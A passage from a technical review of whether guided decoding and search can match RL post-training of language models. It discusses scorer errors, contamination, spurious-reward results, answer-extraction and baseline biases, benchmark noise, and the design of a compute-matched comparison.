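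There is some evidence that one scorer, like one guide model, can serve several targets. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the better scorers improved both Llama and Qwen targets, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer helped a 72-billion-parameter target, which would take a lot of compute to train directly.

Other scorers transferred badly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, searches with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers did worse than majority voting. *Value-Guided Search* trained its value model only on text from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, and predicts that the value model will need retraining as newer models write differently.

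Search can also work without labels by using the target model's own confidence. Li and colleagues' foresight method scores a step by the probability the model assigns to its own continuations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ReClor, a test of logical reading, the expected change in this confidence averaged −0.46 along correct paths and −1.03 along wrong ones, so the signal helps distinguish them. Li and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier decoding methods on six benchmarks, but that doesn't show how the method compares with an RL model.

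### Why more samples can lower accuracy

Drawing more samples can hurt unless the scorer is perfect, because each new sample is also another chance to find a wrong answer that the scorer overrates.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and the scorer gives each of these 0.8. It gives one in 50 wrong answers 0.95 and the rest 0.3. Best-of-N then succeeds only if its samples include a correct answer and none of the wrong answers scored 0.95.

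| Samples | At least one correct | Best-of-N correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 53% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 8% |

The scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 98% of the time, but it nearly always fails with 256 samples.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for general score distributions. Whether a second sample helps depends on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. What happens with very many samples depends only on which group has the highest extreme scores. If the scores follow normal distributions, accuracy first rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong ones have the wider spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches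 up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

samples. If correct answers average one point higher and have a spread of 1, then $n^*$ is about 260 when wrong answers have a spread of 1.3, and only 7 when it is 1.5. Small differences in the scorer can thus decide whether a budget of 64 helps or hurts.

Even when a learned scorer would pick a correct answer given enough samples, its failure rate falls slowly. With a perfect checker, doubling the samples roughly squares the chance of failure, so 10% becomes 1%. Yano and colleagues find that when the learned scorer's scores are normally distributed, doubling the samples only divides the chance of failure by a roughly constant factor.

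Step-by-step search relies more heavily on the scorer because it selects in every round. Snell and colleagues found that it sometimes produced repetitive steps with little content, or solutions of only one or two steps. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. One search returned 660, and the step that introduced this number got the highest score in the solution, 0.87. With a different scorer, the same model found the correct answer, 2220, but used 2,419 tokens instead of 890. The choice of scorer can therefore affect both the accuracy of a search and the number of tokens it uses, even with the same nominal budget.

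Voting gives some protection against scorer errors, because an overrated answer has to turn up repeatedly to win. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on MATH500 with a Skywork scorer, a majority vote over searched solutions gave 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for picking the solution whose weakest step was rated highest.

Another remedy is to stop sampling at $n^*$. Yano and colleagues estimate $n^*$ without labels by fitting two bell curves to the samples' scores and assuming that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. This assumption fails on problems where wrong answers score higher on average.

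In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when the aim is to win pairwise comparisons, provided the scorer usually ranks pairs correctly. They cite an earlier proof of a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong. The decline at large N is therefore a reason to tune N, which requires problems with known answers. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that penalizes answers the base model would rarely write, and prove that its performance doesn't decay as N grows.

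## Which benchmark and baseline choices inflate or hide the gap?

A recovery rate combines three scores: $B$ for the base model, $G$ for guided decoding and $R$ for the RL model.

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{G - B}{R - B}$$

Suppose the true scores are 60% for the base model, 70% for guided decoding and 80% for the RL model, so guided decoding recovers half of the gain from reinforcement learning. If a poor prompt lowers only the base model's score, to 40%, the apparent gain from reinforcement learning doubles to 40 points and the recovery rate rises to 75%. An understated baseline therefore makes both methods look better. If instead a short output cap lowers only the RL model's score, to 75%, the recovery rate rises to 67%. If the program that reads the answers misses some of the guided decoder's correct ones, lowering only its score, to 65%, the recovery rate falls to 25%. Each model's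 reasoning ability is the same in all of these cases, and measured distortions can be this large.

### Problems the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when test problems end up in a model's training data, sometimes with their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by giving models only the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often they could.

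| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One MATH500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect *n*th power, and then answered it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence of memorization, because a model can't work out the answer to a question it hasn't read. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, but found no memorization in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

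Models assign unusually high probability to solutions they have memorized, so contamination inflates the gain from any method that makes a model more likely to write its most probable answer, including power sampling and reinforcement learning. It probably helps power sampling more than reinforcement learning, since recalling a stored answer requires no information from outside the model. The earlier results fit this explanation. On MATH500, power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 6 to 8 points with the two Qwen models but by only 3 with Phi, and on AIME it brought no consistent gain. However, other differences between Phi and Qwen could explain the first result, and AIME's harder problems and longer answers could explain the second. A direct test would apply power sampling to old and new problems of matched difficulty.

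### Rewards that carry no information

A 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who audited several RL papers that year, quote its gains on MATH500:

| Reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 100% |
| Incorrect labels | 24.6 | 85% |
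| Random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 57% |

The same training often failed with Llama and OLMo. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how errors in rewards affect training, reports that the random-reward gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

For comparison, in Karan and Du's tests of the same model on MATH500, power sampling gained 25.2 points over ordinary sampling, and lowering the temperature gained 19.4. The setups differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, if training with coin-toss rewards recovers about three-quarters of the RL gain, a high recovery rate for this model on this benchmark is weak evidence that decoding can replace what a model learns from a correctness reward.

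One proposed explanation for why random rewards can help is GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its previous value. Inside that band, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Below it, the rule blocks further decreases but allows increases, and above it, the rule blocks further increases but allows decreases. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the band on either side, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to leave at the top, which is impossible, so its only net push is upward, and the model drifts towards tokens that were already likely.

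Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found this drift in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO came to prefer whichever option the starting policy had favored, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, behaved as expected.

Researchers disagree about why this should raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues believe it amplifies Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues believe it retrieves memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. It treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

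To test the memorization explanation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until its reward exceeded the best the untrained model had achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

This is good evidence that a correctness reward teaches something beyond recall, but weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole effect on MATH500, because the new test's problems differ from MATH500's in subject as well as novelty. The researchers also gave partial credit for numerically close answers, since exact decimals are hard to match.

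*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates the claim that only Qwen benefits. It describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a math problem. It concludes that the prompt can elicit useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce, and it reports the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because such prompts contain no problem to memorize, the gains can't all come from recalling answers to the training questions. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes contradictory results about RL to how well the model's existing abilities match the task.

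Random-reward training is therefore a useful control for the comparison with guided decoding. If a decoder does no better than this control, it may be doing little besides making the model more consistently produce outputs that were already likely.

### Prompts that handicap the base model

A chat template wraps a question in markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Instruction training teaches a model to use these markers, but a base model may have had little practice with them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official template sharply lowered the MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They note that *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already found better mathematical reasoning without dialogue-style prompts. In their own MATH500 runs, much of the apparent RL gain only brought the model up to the score it reached before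 RL when using greedy decoding and no template.

Chandak and colleagues compared the base-model scores reported in seven widely discussed RL papers with Qwen's official figures and with standardized evaluations from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers had substantially underreported the base model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when tested properly. Possible causes of the low baseline scores include unsuitable prompts and temperatures, shorter output limits, and poor answer parsing.

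One weakness of the audit is that it compares scores from different test setups. Qwen's official scores use prompts with worked examples, while some of the RL papers used none, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't entirely fair. The audit shows that many of the reported gains are uncertain, but only a rerun with the same settings can show how much of each gain remains.

The share of the RL gain that guided decoding appears to achieve depends on the starting score. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published book about training on one or a few GPUs, reports 81.7% before GRPO and 94.9% after it. Azizi and colleagues measured 88.1% for ordinary sampling from the same model and 91.9% for Power-SMC. Power-SMC achieves 78% of the RL gain with Verma's starting score, but 56% with the one from Azizi and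 colleagues. Mixing two setups like this is bad practice, but it gives an idea of the error when a paper copies its baseline from another source.

Running the base model with a poor prompt can also make guided decoding look better than it is. A guide that mainly stops the target model from mishandling the chat format, as the opening "Alright" may have done in the token-replacement experiments, will raise the target's score without improving its reasoning. The fairest baseline is the base model with its own best prompt, chosen on problems outside the test set.

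### Reading the answer out of the text

A program called an answer extractor has to find the final answer in each output. Math prompts often include an instruction to put it inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. RL rewards usually depend on an extractor too, so a model learns during training to put its answer where the extractor can find it.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of an RL gain can come from answer formatting. When asked about a runner's speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its RL version put B in a box. Both were right, but only the RL model got credit under an extractor that reads only boxes. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with this extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that also accepts answers stated in the text.

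Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL releases on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with the more flexible one, so 82% of the gain came from format. The share was similar when language models read the answers instead of the extractor (77%) and when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer (79%).

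But the effect doesn't occur everywhere. On MATH500 and GSM8K, more than 95% of readable answers from both base and RL models contained a box, and extractors that read the box showed almost no format gain. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the multiple-choice gain came from format. Lyu chose which extractors to apply to which benchmarks, so the 82% doesn't measure the error in any published score.

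*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is another counterexample. It scored five training checkpoints on 200 GSM8K problems, and the results under strict and lenient parsing differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The mathematics scores are therefore fairly safe from this problem in comparisons with guided decoding, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, need more caution. Azizi and colleagues counted a GPQA answer only if the output contained an exact letter, and they attribute differences from earlier papers to this rule. The table compares their scores for Qwen2.5-7B with those from Karan and Du.

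| Method | Karan and Du | With the strict parser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| Low temperature | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Recovery rate of Metropolis–Hastings | 53% | 74% |

The strict parser raises the recovery rate by 21 percentage points, almost entirely by lowering the base model's score. With ordinary sampling, all four models that Azizi and colleagues tested scored below 25%, the average for random guessing on four options. The most likely explanation is that many of the models' outputs contained no readable answer letter. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 19.2% to 36.4% with Metropolis–Hastings, and some of that gain may have come from writing a clear letter more often.

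Answer extraction can bias the comparison in either direction. If power sampling keeps the base model's style of answering, an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks its correct but unboxed answers wrong and overstates the RL model's advantage. The same extractor exaggerates a decoder's benefit if the decoder makes the format more consistent, as low temperature may do.

Abstention causes a similar problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. If a model abstains on 20% of four-option questions, guessing on them instead would raise its score by 5 percentage points on average, with no gain in knowledge.

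### Where the output cap falls

A token cap penalizes whichever method needs the most tokens to finish. That is often an RL or distilled model, but a cap can also hurt base models, because some never stop generating. In Lyu's tests, nearly all outputs from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the 2,048-token limit.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkLogit with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Guidance raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.6% to 22.5%, closing 25% of the gap to the distilled model's 45.8%. The distilled model learned from R1's long solutions, so it may not be able to finish the harder problems within 8,192 tokens.

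The short cap could either overstate or understate what guidance achieves. Suppose a cap of 32,768 tokens raised the distilled model to 70%. If the guided target stayed at 22.5%, its share of the gap would fall from 25% to 14%. But guided answers averaged 5,977 tokens on AIME 2025 in the earlier version of the paper, so many of them probably hit the short cap too. With the longer cap, the guided target would keep its 25% share if it reached 28.6%, and its share would rise to 37% if it reached 35%.

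The choice of trained model matters at least as much. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkLogit with s1.1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000 examples. Averaged over six benchmarks, guidance closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to the distilled model. The decoder and its scores are the same in both comparisons, so a recovery rate means little without the name of the trained model.

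A simple way to check whether the length cap biases the scores is to count how many answers reach it and raise it until the scores stop changing. The compute total must then include the longer answers, so removing this bias can make a method look more accurate but less efficient.

### The same model with thinking switched on

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the answer. Verma trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning and compared the trained model with the original on AIME 2024 in two ways.

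| Decoding | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, thinking off | 10.0% | 26.7% | +16.7 |
| Thinking on, average over several seeds | 45.8% | 22.2% | −23.6 |

Verma first counted the greedy result as a success, then concluded that it came mostly from extracting the answer in one attempt. Turning on thinking raised the untrained model's score by 35.8 points, more than twice the gain from training with thinking off. This isn't an equal-compute comparison, because thinking uses many more tokens, but it shows that a starting model's default mode can be a very weak baseline.

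These are one practitioner's results, and the greedy scores use a single answer per problem. Not every kind of training lowered scores with thinking on. Versions that changed fewer weights had scores whose intervals overlapped with the starting model's, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO moves Qwen3-8B towards its thinking mode. Correct answers resembled thinking mode 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong answers to the same question, so rewarding correct answers also favors that style. Reinforcing every answer equally produced almost no shift. For models with two modes, part of an RL gain may therefore be available by turning on thinking mode.

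Testing with thinking mode off favors a model trained with it off, while testing with it on favors a starting model that already reasons well in that mode. Smaller choices, such as the decoding method, also matter. In the GSM8K test from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, greedy decoding scored about 3 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.8, nearly as much as the 3.3-point improvement across training. The improvement appeared with both methods, so the choice between them did not change the conclusion. It would have changed the conclusion if one model had used greedy decoding and the other sampling.

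### How much can 30 problems show?

The AIME benchmark for a given year has 30 problems, 15 from each of that year's two contests. If a model gives one answer to each of $M$ problems and its underlying accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

| Benchmark | Problems | Value of one problem (points) | Standard error at 50% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
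| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Many papers draw several answers per problem and average them. This reduces random variation in the answers but not the luck of which problems are in the test. With $n$ answers per problem and a success rate $p_i$ on problem $i$, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}\right]}$$

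Suppose a model solves half of 30 problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The standard error of its accuracy is 9.1 points with one answer per problem, 7.6 with eight and 7.3 with 64. As with the pass@k curves, adding problems reduces the error more than adding answers.

Comparing two methods on the same problems removes some of this noise, because a hard problem lowers both scores. In Verma's greedy test, training raised the number of solved problems from three to eight. At best, the trained model solved five new problems and lost none. If training had no effect, each changed result would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and all five would go the same way one time in 16, or about 6%. Even this 16.7-point gain therefore misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

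Recovery rates are even noisier. If the difference between ThinkLogit's guided and unguided scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across the AIME 2024 problems, the average difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The observed difference was 7.9 points, so the range within two standard errors is −3.1 to 18.9 points. Dividing by the 31.2-point gap gives a recovery rate between −10% and 61%, even before counting the uncertainty in the gap itself.

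With the same spread, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 400 problems. Verma describes an evaluation in which the ranking of models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. Pooling four years of AIME contests gives 120 problems and halves the standard error, but a model may have memorized the older problems, in which case the larger test is no better.

Noise can favor either method in a single experiment. It becomes a bias when researchers try several settings and publish the best score, a practice that tends to favor whichever method they tuned more.

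### Easy tests and hard tests

A benchmark that both methods nearly solve can hide a large difference between them. In Verma's GSM8K run, Qwen3-4B reached 94.6% after 100 training steps and gained only 0.2 more points by step 250. The standard error on the 1,319 test problems is about 0.6 points at that level. A decoder that scored 94% would look equal to the RL model, even if it could not match that model on harder problems. If a 4-billion-parameter model can saturate GSM8K after a short training run, the benchmark is of little use for comparing methods on current models of that size or larger. MATH500 is also nearly saturated for the strongest models in the earlier comparisons, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% with one answer per problem.

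An easy benchmark can narrow the gap. When the Qwen model used search with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, it trailed the distilled model by 4.4 points on MATH500 but by 30 points on AIME 2024.

Easier tests generally favor guided decoding. Sampling and search need the base model to produce a good answer reasonably often, and on hard problems it may almost never produce one. The ThinkLogit results only partly fit this pattern. Guidance closed 38% of the gap on the hardest level of MATH problems, 25% on AIME 2024 and 41% on AIME 2025. These tests are small, so the differences between those shares could easily be due to chance.

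A test can also be too hard. If the base model solves one AIME problem and the RL model solves two, the whole gain is a single problem, so one answer can move a decoder's recovery rate from 0% to 100%. The most informative problems are those that at least one method solves sometimes but not always.

Generated problems, like the arithmetic set from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, can be new and adjustable in difficulty, from one step to 20. But they cover a very narrow skill, so they are better as a check on other benchmarks than as a replacement.

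The table lists the likely direction of each bias. Several can occur together, and some push in opposite directions.

| Choice | Likely direction of bias | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old problems with a Qwen model | Inflates gains from both methods, probably more for power sampling | Use problems newer than the model, a second model family and a random-reward control |
| Unsuitable prompt for the base model | Inflates the RL gain and usually the recovery rate | Choose the best prompt for each model on separate problems |
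| Box-only or letter-only extraction | Favors methods that have learned the expected format, often RL | Score the same outputs again with an extractor that accepts other formats |
| Short output cap | Penalizes the method that writes longer answers | Report how many answers hit the cap and raise it until scores settle |
| Weak trained model as the comparison | Inflates the recovery rate | Name the model and its training, and include a strong one |
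| Thinking mode off | Favors a model trained with thinking off | Test both models in both modes and count the tokens |
| One 30-problem test | Either way by chance; towards the more heavily tuned method if researchers report the best run | Use several hundred problems and intervals for the paired difference |
| Easy or saturated benchmark | Hides differences and usually favors guided decoding | Add problems that the models solve only some of the time |

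## How would a fair comparison be run?

No published study appears to compare guided decoding with an RL version of the same base model at equal FLOPs. A fair test would also need equal tuning, the same choice of decoders for both models, and far more than 30 problems. Several studies have matched compute budgets to answer related questions, and their designs show which methods to copy and how matching can go wrong.

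### Studies that matched budgets

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for matching compute. It tested elaborate prompting methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models, using 100 questions from each of five datasets and at most 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. A majority vote used 20 calls, a debate among six copies of a model over three rounds used 18, and Reflexion, in which a model criticizes its answer and tries again, used 19.

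At equal budgets, voting beat debate and Reflexion on four datasets and roughly tied on the fifth. Counting calls instead of tokens understated voting's advantage, because each debater has to read the others' answers, which takes many more tokens than answering independently. But on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a tree search clearly beat voting when run with GPT-4 and lost to it when run with GPT-3.5.

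In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma, He and colleagues compared two modes of the model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In one, the model reasoned at length as usual. In the other, they supplied an empty reasoning section so that the model went straight to its solution. Whenever an answer reached the token limit, they forced the model to state a final answer.

With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the direct mode scored 51.3% and the reasoning mode 28.9%. On most benchmarks the direct mode stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens. Near 3,500, the reasoning mode scored higher with one attempt, but the direct mode scored higher with two or more. These limits put a model trained to write long reasoning at a disadvantage, since it has to guess an answer when the limit cuts its reasoning off. The model is also distilled and has the same weights in both modes, so the result doesn't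 show what reinforcement learning adds.

In the study, the size of the gap at a matched budget depended heavily on the choice of score. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per answer, the direct mode led by 13.7 points on pass@k but by only 3.3 points, or one problem, under majority voting.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) plotted pass@k at equal token budgets for larger systems, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The thinking and non-thinking models performed about equally on MATH500, but the thinking models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. This pattern could mean that long reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that the non-thinking models no longer benefited from having seen the problems before. The first explanation is less convincing because human contestants did better on AIME 2025 than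 on AIME 2024.

To separate the two, the researchers switched to puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. At equal token budgets, the non-thinking models did as well or better on small puzzles, the thinking models did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that models can seem to fail at reasoning when they have hit an output limit or been given an unsolvable puzzle. This objection applies mostly to the large puzzles, so the equal-budget results on the small and medium ones probably stand.

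The closest direct comparison from 2026 is *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, which applied 24 decoding settings to Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version on MATH500. With up to 4 answers per problem, the RL model had the higher pass@k under every setting. The base model caught up under 2 settings with 8 answers per problem, and under 13 settings with 16 answers. But the budgets appear to be measured in answers instead of FLOPs, so they don't account for any difference in answer length.

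*TARo* (2026) estimates FLOPs but does not compare against an RL model. On MATH500, its token-by-token steering of Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.8%, compared with 56.4% for a vote over eight answers, which used four times as much compute. On MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, steering scored 0.8 points lower. The estimate assumes a 2,048-token context for every method, so it would not count the extra compute if steering made the answers longer, as it did with ThinkLogit.

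### Equal budget or equal accuracy?

An experimenter can compare accuracy at a fixed compute budget, or compare the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. The two comparisons can give different winners, as in the invented curves below. One unit of budget is the compute the base model uses for one plain answer.

| Budget | Base model with guidance | RL model with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
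| 4 | 58% | 60% |
| 16 | 66% | 63% |
| 64 | 70% | 65% |

At a budget of 16, guidance scores 3 points higher than the RL model. But the RL model needs only 4 units to reach 60% accuracy, while guidance needs about 5.7 (drawing straight lines between the points on a logarithmic axis). Guidance needs 32 units to reach 68%, which the RL model doesn't reach within the range tested.

The two comparisons can give different winners because the curves cross. If one method's curve were higher everywhere, that method would win at every budget and every target. When a paper reports only one budget or one target, that choice can therefore decide the winner, even unintentionally. The remedy is to publish both curves in full and state where they cross.

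Compute at equal accuracy is also the noisier measure wherever a curve is flat. In the example, going from 16 to 64 units of compute adds only 2 points to the RL model's score, so a one-point error in that score would change the estimated compute by a factor of two.

The choice of unit can have the same effect. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) tests a method that splits its compute between revising old answers and drawing new ones. At equal FLOPs on MATH500, the method matched the accuracy of majority voting with 41% of the sequential steps. When both were limited to 8,000 sequential steps, their accuracy was also equal, but voting used less than half the FLOPs. A user who wants answers quickly would therefore prefer the revision method, while the operator of a busy server would prefer voting because it uses less compute.

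### One experiment in full

The experiment below uses FLOPs as its main unit and also records waiting time. Its lengths and counts are illustrative.

**Models.** The researchers start with a 7-billion-parameter base model, ideally one with public pretraining data so they can search it for test problems. They train it with GRPO to get the RL model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues took two useful precautions at this stage, removing training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 and picking the final checkpoint on separate validation problems. The guided method uses two 1-billion-parameter guides from the same family, one with the same GRPO training and one without.

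Both 7-billion-parameter models answer with plain decoding, with majority voting and with guided decoding. When the budget allows several guided answers, the same voting rule picks among them. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) used this kind of control to compare sampling budgets in *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, changing only the number of samples and keeping the temperature, length limit and answer-selection rule the same.

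The RL model should be tested with all three decoders because it can gain from them too. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) reports that a vote over seven answers raised an RL-trained model from the database company Databricks from 73.56% to 75.68% on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. The small RL-trained guide should also answer the problems alone, since it may account for most of the guided score.

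**Budgets.** One unit is the average compute for an unguided answer from the base model, here 2,000 tokens. Suppose that the RL model writes 4,000 tokens with or without guidance, and that the guided base model writes 3,000. The two guides add 2 billion parameters to the 7 billion of the model they guide, so a guided token takes 9/7 as much compute as an unguided one. A guided base answer takes 1.9 units, an unguided RL answer 2, and a guided RL answer 2.6. The table shows how many complete answers each budget allows.

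| Budget | Base, voting | Base, guided | RL, voting | RL, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 64 | 64 | 33 | 32 | 24 |

At a compute budget of 1, only the base model can finish. The researchers can force the others to answer at the limit, as Ma and colleagues did, but should also plot their complete answers at the compute they actually used. At a budget of 4, the RL model gains nothing from voting, because a vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, is right exactly as often as a single answer.

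Each of the six combinations of model and decoder is tuned by trying 20 settings on the same 300 problems, none of which appear in the test. The settings cover the prompt, the temperature and, where it applies, the strength of guidance. If the models have a thinking mode, both need testing with it on and off, because Verma found that switching it could turn a gain from training into a loss.

The test should include both old and newly written problems, with easy and hard ones in each group. Otherwise, a lower score on the new problems could mean either that they are harder or that the models had memorized some of the old ones. Researchers should match old and new problems by how often people solve them. If they used the base model's success rate instead, problems it had memorized would look easy, and the matching would hide the effect of memorization.

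**Scoring.** Drawing one pool of answers per problem and reusing it for every budget saves compute. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) drew 128 answers per problem, then estimated voting accuracy for each k from 500 random subsets of k answers. At k = 128 every subset is the full pool, so the pool should be at least twice as large as the biggest vote. This experiment therefore needs 128 base answers, 64 RL answers, 66 guided base answers and 48 guided RL answers per problem, which together take about 506 units of compute.

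The researchers then compute the difference between two methods on each problem and average it. To get an interval, they resample the problems 10,000 times, keeping all the answers to a problem together. They should also publish the results for each problem, because nobody else can run a paired test without them, as Kashaniyan and Jannesari point out about their own tables. On 1,319 MATH problems, they report scores of 31.5% and 29.7% at two budgets. Each score has an interval of about ±2.5 points, and a reader can't tell from those intervals alone whether the 1.8-point difference is real.

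### How many problems does it take?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference between two methods, and let $\delta$ be the true average difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of problems is roughly

$$M = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\delta$ set at 3 points, the result depends on $\sigma$. The first two rows below use values of $\sigma$ calculated from confidence intervals that Zhang, Lu and colleagues published for 120 AIME problems. The values in the other rows are based on assumptions.

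| Comparison | $\sigma$ (points) | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 answers, token replacement against a forced opening word | 12.6 | 140 |
| Pass@256, token replacement against the RL model | 28.5 | 710 |
| One voted answer each, methods disagree on 15% of problems | 38.6 | 1,300 |
| One voted answer each, different problems for each method, 50% accuracy | | 4,400 per method |

In the third row, "disagree" means that one method is right and the other wrong. If the methods disagreed on 30% of problems, the requirement would double to about 2,600. The first row is probably too optimistic for most tests, because models of that size fail most AIME problems with any decoder, so the differences stay small.

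About 1,300 problems is therefore a sensible target for comparing voted answers, though the requirement may be lower because averaging over many subsets of the pool should reduce the noise somewhat. With the 400 problems estimated earlier for a spread of 30 points, a 3-point difference would be two standard errors from zero, and a study would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 785 problems.

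At 506 units each, 1,300 problems take as much compute as 660,000 plain answers, more than the 480,000 for one GRPO pass in the break-even example. The amount of compute required may be why nobody seems to have run the experiment. The main Qwen2.5-7B test in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* took about 461 H100 GPU-hours with at most 16 answers per problem.

The estimate covers one comparison, which the researchers should name in advance, such as the guided base model against the RL model with voting at 16 units. Testing all four budgets with a correction for multiple tests would take about 40% more problems. If the 1,300 problems are split equally into easy, hard and new, the experiment can detect differences of about 5 points within each group. Testing whether guidance helps the base model more than the RL model takes about twice as many problems, because it means estimating the difference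 between two noisy differences.

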